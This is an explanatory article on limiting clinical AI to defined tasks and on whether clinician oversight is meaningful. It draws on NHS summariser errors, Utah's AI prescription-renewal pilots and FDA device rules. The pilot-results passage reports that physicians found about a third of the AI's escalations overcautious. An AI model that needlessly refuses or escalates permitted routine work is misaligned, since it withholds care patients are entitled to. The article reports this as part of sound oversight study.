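# Restricting AI to defined clinical tasks and whether clinician oversight remains real

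## Task limits and clinician oversight: the basics

Clinical AI is software that uses information about a patient to produce something a clinician would otherwise have to work out or write, such as a risk estimate, a reading of a scan, a draft letter or a proposed prescription. Hospitals, regulators and developers try to keep it safe by confining it to a defined task and making a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other qualified professional) answerable for its output. The task limits are a written statement of what the AI may do, for which patients, from which inputs, and when it must stop or hand over. Clinician oversight means checking the output afterwards, and either safeguard can be formally in place but have very little effect.

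A healthy London man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, linked the letter to a summary in the man's medical record. An AI tool called Annie had generated the summary. The man had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, which the summary did not mention. It listed chest pain, breathlessness, "likely angina", Type 2 diabetes and a set of drugs with doses, and it gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

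Annie had task limits. Matthew Noble, who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS) about the case, said the tool only suggests codes and a summary to a human reviewer. Its maker, Anima Health, had registered it with the UK regulator as a Class I device, the low-risk class that also covers bandages and examination lights. A product's class depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose its manufacturer declares. A summary that adds a diagnosis to someone's record has much the same effect as a diagnosis because other staff act on it, even though summarising letters sounds like clerical work. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that makers of some Class I tools were scrambling to register in a stricter class because they ought to be there already. Anima was one of the companies applying.

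Oversight failed even though the reviewer noticed the errors. A medical summariser at the practice (a post that British practices often give to administrative staff) began correcting them, but got distracted and saved the original version. A nurse at an unrelated blood test questioned the diagnosis by asking the patient about it. Noble called the summariser's slip a one-off human error. Another NHS employee thought such slips "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. One case can't show which view is right. That would require counting how many errors reviewers notice and how many they fix.

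The summariser seems to have had the power to correct the record but lost track of what was happening. Nominal oversight is worse, because a clinician signs off on decisions and is held responsible for them without the time, information or power to change them.

### The kinds of clinical AI

A risk score turns a patient's record into a number, such as the chance of developing sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. An image reader marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, a scan or a photograph. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) points out that the law treats the two differently: hospitals often build their own emergency-department risk scores with no regulator involved, while diagnostic AI in radiology counts as medical device software.

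Drafting tools, such as Annie, write text for a clinician to send or file. They include AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. Doctors in England use twenty-seven different scribes, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, has collected some of their mistakes. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so a patient was wrongly informed that they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another recorded that a doctor had advised staying on Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Because the notes read fluently, a busy doctor glancing over one before signing can easily overlook a missing word.

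General chatbots answer whatever a clinician types, so their task limits are loose or missing unless someone adds them. Some companies build narrower versions for medicine, such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions. An AI agent goes further by carrying out a series of steps in other software. It might look up a kidney test result, work out a dose, fill in the prescription and, if the hospital allows it, place the order.

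### Decision support and autonomous action

Decision support is software that informs or advises a clinician, who makes the decision. An AI acts autonomously when its clinical decision takes effect without a clinician approving that case first. The difference depends more on how a hospital connects the software than on the model inside it. A sepsis score that appears on a doctor's screen is decision support, but if a high score automatically triggers an antibiotic order, the system is acting autonomously. Regulators and researchers grade the several steps between these two arrangements as levels of autonomy. More autonomous systems rely more on escalation, in which the AI hands a case to a clinician because it falls outside the AI's limits or raises a safety concern. A clinician who sees only the escalated cases cannot correct mistakes in the others in time.

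The American Medical Informatics Association's (AMIA) *Proposed Policy Positions* call for the strictest regulatory scrutiny of fully autonomous systems and describe clinician-mediated tools as generally seen as lower risk. That lower rating depends on the clinician catching the system's errors. If she approves everything, patients get the error rate of an autonomous system under the lighter rules meant for advisory tools. In 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The policy also asks for "meaningful" physician oversight, which is much harder to specify than a requirement for a physician's signature.

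### What the reviewing clinician has to do

Toro-Tobon writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This is usually called "human in the loop". The reviewer has to understand what the output means, check it against the patient, disagree when it doesn't fit, and take responsibility for the result.

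Toro-Tobon gives the example of a thyroid ultrasound. A specialist judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy, and she is liable for the delay if the AI turns out to be right. Overriding involves more work and personal risk for her than agreeing does, whichever of them is correct, so a reviewer in her position has good reasons not to disagree even though she can in principle.

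Understanding the output is a problem too. AMIA notes that clinicians are trained in medicine, not computation, yet hospitals expect them to know when an algorithm has gone wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to AI reviewer, a "final filter" who often has little insight into how the AI reached its conclusion. The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that rushed care leaves little time for careful checking, and that care is most rushed where money is shortest, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen say that oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene, according to Duke Health's *Comment* on their paper.

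Real review is still possible, and draft replies to patients' messages are a fairly encouraging example. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. Evaluators often rated the AI's text as good as clinicians' own or better, but in live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, which may be why the time savings were inconsistent. In one exchange from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study, the AI drafted 103 words about a patient's knee and elbow pain and the physician sent 59, and such heavy editing is decent evidence that somebody read the draft.

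The same draft, though, ended by stating that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named person. The software wrote this before anyone had reviewed the draft. UC San Diego Health tried to make the review harder to skip. Its doctors get no "send now" button and must either edit the draft or start a blank reply, as the health system's Christopher Longhurst explained in HealthITAnalytics' *Will clinicians become dependent on artificial intelligence tools*. This guarantees that a doctor opens the draft, but not that she reads it.

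The oversight described so far involves one clinician and one output. AMIA calls "human-in-the-loop" "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and divides it into four loops. The familiar one is the clinical loop, at the point of care. In the other three, people help design the tool, decide whether and where to deploy it, and monitor it after it goes live. These are also necessary, because a doctor at the bedside can't make up for a hospital's decision to buy the wrong product.

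### Counting errors

Two rates describe how well a test or an AI tells sick people from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the AI flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Suppose an image reader checks 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease (the numbers are invented):

| | Disease present (50 patients) | Disease absent (950 patients) |
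|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 45 | 95 |
| AI clears the patient | 5 | 855 |
| Rate | Sensitivity: 45/50 = 90% | Specificity: 855/950 = 90% |

Although both rates are 90%, 95 of the 140 patients the AI flags are healthy, so about two flags in three are false alarms. The proportion depends on how common the disease is. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same AI would raise 450 correct flags and 50 false ones. A clinician who learns to trust a tool in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, can therefore greatly overestimate how reliable its flags are in a screening programme.

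Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. The Regulatory Review describes it as trusting AI recommendations and ignoring contradictory information from other sources. A clinician may follow wrong advice, for example by sending one of the 95 healthy patients whom the AI flagged for a biopsy. She may also miss what the system missed and send home one of the five sick patients whom it cleared. Researchers have produced both kinds of mistake in experiments. The misses seem harder to catch, because there are 171 correct clearances for every wrong one and no flag prompts a second look.

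The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewing clinician detects and corrects. In the example, the AI makes 100 errors, 95 false alarms and 5 misses. If the clinician corrects 70 of the false alarms and one of the misses, her overall catch rate is 71%. That figure hides her catch rate of only 20% for misses, which leave sick patients untreated. Reviewers also add errors through wrong overrides, in which they replace a correct AI output with an incorrect decision. If this clinician dismisses four of the 45 correct flags, she causes four sick patients to be missed, more than the one she rescued.

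In ordinary practice, a hospital doesn't know which AI outputs are wrong, so it can't directly measure how many errors reviewers catch. One way around this is the seeded error, a mistake deliberately placed in AI output to test whether reviewers notice it.

A catch rate can also fall over time. Automation drift is a gradual shift from checking an AI's outputs to approving them unchecked, without anyone deciding to make that change. A doctor who reads every draft in the first month may be skimming them a year later, and each step feels sensible because the tool has usually been right.

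Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after working with AI. It would weaken review even by attentive clinicians, because a reviewer who can no longer read a scan herself has nothing to compare the AI's output with. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of respondents had at least mild concern about skill loss; 70% were somewhat or very concerned about students and trainees, but only 28% about themselves. The survey didn't measure skill, and people may be poor judges of their own.

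### A short history

Starting in the 1970s, researchers wrote medical knowledge as if-then rules that computers could apply. Hospital prescribing systems later used such rules to alert doctors to problems such as dangerous drug interactions. The alerts were so frequent that doctors began dismissing most of them, a habit hospital staff call alert fatigue.

Computer-aided detection for mammography marks suspicious spots on a breast X-ray so that the radiologist looks again. The FDA first approved it in 1998, and American clinics adopted it widely. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with or without it. They found no improvement in accuracy, even though the tool had a narrow task and regulatory approval, and a specialist reviewed every mark.

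In 2018 the FDA authorised the first autonomous diagnostic device, which screens for diabetic eye disease. Language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it, entered clinical work in 2023, when hospitals began using them to draft replies to patients. A mammography tool can only mark mammograms, but one language model can summarise a letter, suggest a diagnosis or propose a dose, depending on the request, so the people who deploy it have to set its limits.

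### How widely doctors use AI

In the AMA's survey of US physicians, 72% named at least one use of AI in their practice. The most quoted US figure is 81%, which AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) presents as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The survey's chart labels that figure "any awareness or use", and it includes another 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offers. The 72% is therefore the better number for use. It is still nearly double the 2023 figure, although the AMA also lengthened its list of possible uses, so the comparison slightly overstates the growth.

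Most of this use involves text. Summarizing medical research was the most common use at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Drafting replies to patients rose from 9% to 19%, and help with diagnosis from 12% to 17%.

Daily use of AI now seems to be common among physicians. In a November 2026 survey by Doximity, more than half of physicians said they use AI every day (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). Doximity runs an online network for doctors and sells them AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

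Usage logs avoid the problem of self-report. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 JAMA study of about 950,000 American clinicians on OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the questions and diagnosis for 13.9%. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), and the study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

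Nonalgorithmic notes that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. Such questions made up 88% of the total in emergency medicine and 35% in the specialty with the lowest share. This is reasonable, and doctors used textbooks the same way, but the case for clinician review assumes that the reviewer knows enough to spot a bad answer, and many of these clinicians are asking because they don't know the subject. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most relative to their numbers.

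Only 8% of the physicians Doximity surveyed said that their institution's process for making decisions about AI is clear and that they understand its policies. Another 47% called the process "still evolving".

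## Writing the limits of a task

A hospital can hold an AI to its limits only if they are written precisely enough to check. "Assists with prescriptions" is too loose, because almost anything an AI did with a prescription would fit it. A usable statement starts from a single action, such as renewing an existing prescription. It specifies which patients the AI may serve, which inputs it may rely on (a photo of a pill bottle, a pharmacy record, the patient's own answers) and which outputs it may produce. It also lists the drugs and patients excluded from the start, and the triggers for escalating a case that turns out to be unsuitable partway through.

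The remaining parts apply to people. Clinicians need a schedule for reviewing the AI's work, and the operator needs to know what to report and to whom. The permission also needs an end date, so that the AI continues only if someone decides it should.

Utah may soon require its hospitals to write down much of this. Under a draft bill the state posted in November 2026, a hospital would have to record six things about every AI tool it runs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). These are which version is running, how much the tool does before a clinician decides, which patients it covers, who may act on its output and when a clinician must step in, who is told about failures, and who is legally responsible for the tool. The version matters because a supplier can replace the model while the written limits stay the same.

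Most tools do several things, so the hospital first has to split up the work. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sets out a procedure for dividing a workflow into separate tasks, such as summarising a record or reviewing medication, and giving each a tier based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task depends on a physician's grasp of the context. The hospital then adds review wherever a mistake would be severe or irreversible, and names who may act on the output and who must supervise. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends similarly sorting actions into those the AI may carry out alone, those a clinician must confirm and those the AI must escalate.

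In setting the limits of a task, how easily a doctor can check the AI's work matters as much as the risk. She can check a drafted letter against the record in a minute or two, but she can't check a patient history that way if only the AI took it.

### Five levels of autonomy

The statement must also specify how much the AI may do without a clinician. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale. The examples in the table are invented and all concern one patient's blood-pressure tablets.

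| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Shows that the supply runs out on Friday |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a decision | Suggests that a renewal looks appropriate |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a clinician must release | Fills in the renewal and waits for a physician's approval |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, with nobody approving that case first | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy |
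| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adjusts it | Changes the drug or dose as new readings arrive |

The most important steps on this scale are from A1 to A2 and from A2 to A3. At A1, a doctor who receives advice still has to write the order herself, which makes her think about the drug and the dose. At A2, the AI prepares actions that are ready to carry out, so she only has to click to approve a finished order. At A3, she no longer has to click. Liu and Liu require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A physician who approves forty renewals at once isn't authorising each case specifically, so the arrangement doesn't meet their definition of A2.

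Liu and Liu apply the scale to a task and an action within a particular workflow. Utah's best-known pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, shows why one label for the whole product wouldn't work. At first, a physician has to approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, which is A2. In the next phase, the AI may send renewals itself, which is A3. The company can make that switch without changing the model. Its chatbot also explains medical conditions to the public, which is A0. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the related point that a highly capable system has little delegated authority if a clinician must approve its actions.

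The scale doesn't distinguish between an AI whose every renewal is reviewed by a physician the next day and one whose work physicians only sample, because levels depend on what happens before an action. It also doesn't measure reliability. Liu and Liu say that their worked examples don't establish that any delegated action is safe, and that independent researchers still need to test whether different people would assign the same levels. They treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital may reasonably stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

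### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office and an industry's regulator can temporarily suspend state rules for one company to find out whether those rules need changing. Normally, only licensed clinicians may authorise prescription renewals. The terms for Doctronic are public in the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The service went live in January 2026. The agreement covers only state rules, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

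Doctronic's AI may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, so any new dose has to come from a clinician. The company may not use the permission for anything else it sells. These limits are good in that an auditor with the prescription records could find every breach.

The AI may renew only drugs on an attached list, which contained 192 drugs according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis by the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello. Most are familiar, such as statins, antidepressants, inhalers and birth control pills. The AI may not renew injectables or controlled substances (drugs the law specially restricts, usually because people misuse them). Although renewal is a narrow task, its risks vary widely, because the original list also included blood thinners,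 steroids and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

An outside company first verifies the patient's identity to a federal standard for remote identity checks. The patient then photographs the old label or the pill bottle, and the AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician. Next, the AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works and whether they have had the right blood tests. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms and recent changes in health.

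**Escalation.** Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal they doubt back to a physician. The AI must also escalate when information conflicts, when the patient's condition suggests a complication, or when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement gives no figures for those thresholds, so an auditor could not check whether the AI escalated every complex case, though they could check whether it escalated every mismatched dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that companies must treat escalation as a sign that the tool is working correctly.

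For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the middle phase as a 10% sample, which would be a much lighter check than the full review in the signed text.

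The agreement lists the key measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them, which is probably its main weakness. Utah did better in its next agreement, with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. Legion must exceed 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and reach 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

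**Reporting and expiry.** Doctronic reports every month on the renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, complaints, and any harm it learns of. Harm can go unreported, because a patient who ends up in hospital has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The agreement lasts 12 months, and either side can end it at any time for any reason.

A prescription has to carry a clinician's name even when an AI has issued it. The state therefore agreed not to discipline a clinician who relies on Doctronic's AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or with other providers. This comes close to describing nominal oversight in writing, and it makes it harder to decide who is to blame when a renewal harms someone. A physician reviews each renewal during the first phase, but later most prescriptions could carry the name of someone who never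 saw the case.

#### Where the pilot stands

Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. The original term ended in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running on 1 December, so the state has presumably extended it. The state's FAQ doesn't report that any drugs have moved to the second phase.

The signed agreement counted patients across the whole programme. Under the revised rule in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the Office's approval. This is an improvement because, under a single total, 250 patients on statins and blood-pressure tablets could have allowed blood thinners to be renewed without review, even if no physician had ever checked a blood-thinner renewal.

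The size of the improvement depends on how broad the groups are. Doctronic's list already sorts drugs into classes, and the class for pain and inflammation contains ibuprofen, hay-fever tablets, asthma inhalers and the lupus drug hydroxychloroquine. If the state uses those classes as its groups, 250 reviews could still include hardly any of the riskier drugs.

### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Out of every 100 requests, then, physicians would have wanted more information on six or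 seven that the AI was ready to renew and found about nine escalations unnecessary.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The pilot was still in a phase that originally covered 250 patients, so the results may well rest on a few hundred requests at most. Even 250 patients would reveal little about rare harms.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been conscientious, but they were judging their employer's main product, and the state has since started an independent review. The agreement rate also improved in a questionable way. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one physician accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Because the second physician saw only disputed cases, a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair test would also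 have sent some accepted renewals to a second physician to see how many drew an objection.

The State of Utah reported in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the state's medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable point in Doctronic's favour. If physicians often differ on renewals, no system could reach 100% agreement, and 91% may be close to the maximum.

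A larger problem is that the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient has felt dizzy for a month, and the AI never asks about it or asks in a way that the patient misunderstands. The AI then recommends renewal, and the physician reads a history that doesn't mention dizziness and agrees. Both are wrong because they don't know about the dizziness, but the case counts as a success. The 91% therefore measures the AI's reasoning from a given history much better than it measures whether the history was complete. Testing completeness would require interviewing a sample of patients again or comparing the AI's notes with their medical records.

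There is only limited evidence on harm. About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated none of the cases in which physicians disagreed with its AI above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, which the Office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

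### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They objected mainly to the idea that a renewal is routine. They wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because someone has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Otherwise patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen supported the call for suspension in May.

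The state refused the next day. Officials said in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that the AI's assessment mirrors a clinician's, and that the AI can't change treatment and must escalate anything complex. Patients also have to see a clinician regularly. The officials offered the board a role in examining the data and future proposals.

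This reply works for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move past that phase, and the reply does much less to show that an AI can do the reassessment alone. The board also seems right about what kind of task this is. Doctronic's own proposal calls refills "repetitive administrative tasks" but then describes an eight-part medical interview, and a task that requires a medical interview isn't administrative. The Office itself came close to conceding this two weeks later, when it wrote that Doctronic was, in practice, "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure".

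However, the board's argument doesn't show that physicians do the reassessment well. In many practices, a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests and barely looks at recent results. An AI that asks every patient about side effects might be an improvement on that. A comparison of patients who renew prescriptions through Doctronic with similar patients who renew through an ordinary practice would settle the question, but nobody has yet published one.

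### What the AI can't see in a pharmacy record

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made its remark about clinical judgment in a memorandum of 6 May 2026 on whether the AI should have to see a patient's medical record. A Surescripts record shows what a pharmacy dispensed but leaves out blood tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and the notes of a hospital doctor who decided that a drug should stop. One of the Office's examples is a patient on a common type of antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Antidepressants can set off mania in people with the condition, but the new diagnosis would not change the pharmacy record.

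The Office weighed three options. Under a hard requirement, the AI could renew a drug only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician. Under a soft requirement, Doctronic would recommend both and record the reason if the patient refused. The last option was to change nothing. The Office chose the soft requirement.

It gave two main reasons. The first was that ordinary care often does no better. Pharmacists in Utah can already give emergency refills from their own files, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met. The Office admitted that this comparison has limits, because a pharmacist at least talks to the patient, and past results matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's service is meant for. The second reason was that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record would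 matter most.

That second reason looks weak. Earlier in the memorandum, the Office gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which blood tests are relevant, and both are on Doctronic's list. The Office also worried about access, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But under the hard requirement, those people could still have qualified through the free video visit, so the rule would have excluded only people who declined the visit. The stricter option would probably have had smaller drawbacks than the Office suggested.

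The memorandum is more convincing on individual drugs, where some of its limits are among the best written in the programme. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, certain new medicines and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would get 30 days' supply at first, see a physician at around day 90 and have current lab results on file. The AI could never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter. Someone could check all of these rules from the records, unlike a rule about "clinical complexity".

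The Office also proposed removing flecainide, and asked Doctronic to delete the claim in its terms of service that it couldn't be liable for malpractice. Flecainide and butalbital have since come off the list. Butalbital, a habit-forming sedative in some headache pills, was an odd inclusion because the list was meant for drugs with little potential for abuse.

### Acne and the newer pilots

Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that Utah announced three more health pilots in October 2026, which could eventually deliver medication and care plans without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither pilot had started by early October. Nolla Health's acne pilot is the most interesting of the three because its AI makes a diagnosis and writes the first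 prescription, neither of which Doctronic is allowed to do.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Renews an existing prescription | Diagnoses acne, issues a first prescription and refills it |
| Patients | Utah residents with a verified prescription | Utah adults without severe acne |
| Drugs | About 190, for many conditions | A short list of creams and gels |
| Review before issue | 250 patients at first; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | 100 patients |
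| Review after issue | All renewals for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% each month | Daily for 500 patients, then a weekly sample |
| End date | October 2026, apparently extended | 5 October 2027 |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the Nolla review schedule. The state's FAQ gives slightly different terms for pilots of this kind. Two independent physicians approve each prescription at the start, and later reviews are weekly and then monthly. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, the FAQ also sets a pass mark. To leave the first stage, a company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" (cases the AI should have blocked). A serious adverse event sends the whole pilot back to full physician review.

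Nolla's task is probably safer than renewing prescriptions, although starting a drug is a bigger clinical step than renewing one and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy regards it that way. The wrong acne cream may irritate someone's skin for a few weeks, while wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. Nolla's exclusions are also more concrete. Its AI must turn away or escalate anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone whose acne scores above 3.5 on a severity scale that normally runs from 0 to 4.

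A numerical limit can look more reliable than it is. Nolla's AI works from photographs of the face and structured answers, so the severity score presumably depends on the AI's own reading of the photograph. If the AI underrates a severe case, it will exceed its limit without detecting the error. Reviewers would have to score the photographs themselves to notice. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but that rate could hide mistakes on severe cases if those are rare.

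### Narrow limits and broad ones

The strongest argument for narrow limits is that people can test an AI that works within them. If an AI performs one action under fixed rules, 250 reviewed cases all test much the same thing, and a failure points to a specific problem that somebody can fix. A general medical chatbot gets a different question every time, so a good record on headaches is little evidence of how it handles kidney disease. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy began with refills because the task is narrow and "the safety question is easy to state plainly". Narrow limits also let people stop one action without shutting everything down, as Utah did when it removed two drugs.

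Patients' problems can fall outside those limits, though. Someone who asks for more antidepressants may need a different diagnosis. Someone on six drugs may get six defensible renewals when they need a doctor to look at all six together and stop two. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost at once for a second or third prescription. The company's AI checks for interactions at each renewal, but it isn't allowed to stop or replace a drug. The best it can do for such a patient is to escalate, which requires it to recognise a problem outside its task.

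Escalation also costs money, since a physician must handle each case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes its agreements "so that a company gains nothing by escalating less", but that is hard to achieve when the company pays the physicians. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has already said that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals now that physicians have called some escalations overcautious. The state welcomes caution and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic retunes the system, the earlier figures on its agreement with physicians will no longer describe the AI in use, and the physicians' reviews ought to start again from zero.

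Narrow limits also tend to widen. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes and weight loss, and the State of Utah told the medical board that it had about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate. TechTarget reports that Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier significantly changes a tool after adoption without the original level of scrutiny. She also sits on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI, so Utah has invited such criticism. A written list of drugs helps control this expansion because each addition needs approval and leaves a record, whereas a looser permission, such as one for "routine medications", could expand without anyone's approval.

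Much of the conflict between narrow and broad limits goes away if the hospital sets what the AI may do separately from what information it sees. An AI can be allowed to do very little and still be required to review a lot of information first. Doctronic's agreement limited both the AI's actions and its information about the patient, and the soft requirement on medical records only partly corrects the lack of information. An AI that could see the full record would have a reason to escalate the case of the patient with the new bipolar diagnosis. With only the pharmacy record, it would learn of the diagnosis only if the patient mentioned it.

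## Making the limits binding in law

Utah can hold Doctronic to its limits because the company signed an agreement that contains them. Most clinical AI is not covered by such an agreement, and its limits come mainly from medical device law, which controls what a manufacturer may sell and for what purpose. The European Union and several US states have also started to regulate what the clinician does.

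### What intended use decides

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intention largely from the maker's labels, advertising and design, and much less from the underlying technology. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. One company can therefore put a language model inside a regulated device while another sells the same model as an unregulated writing assistant.

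Many AI devices reach the market through FDA clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Clearance covers a stated use, so a company cleared to sell an X-ray reader for adults can't advertise it for children without going back to the FDA.

Clearance doesn't bind clinicians in the same way, because federal law lets them use a legally marketed device for any condition in their own patients. A radiologist who runs a child's X-ray through a tool cleared only for adults breaks no device rule, even if nobody has tested the tool on children. She may face a malpractice claim if the child is harmed. A hospital that wants to prevent such use has to set its own limits.

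### Four criteria for exempt decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from device law. Software must meet four criteria to be excluded, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. Because the document is guidance, it describes what the FDA intends to do and doesn't bind anyone. The table applies the criteria to two examples from the guidance.

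| Criterion | Ranked list of chemotherapy drugs | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Meets it | Meets it |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Meets it | Meets it |
| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Meets it by offering options | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
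| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis of the advice, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | Meets it by showing the studies behind the ranking | Fails, because the decision is too urgent for review |
| Result | Exempt | Medical device |

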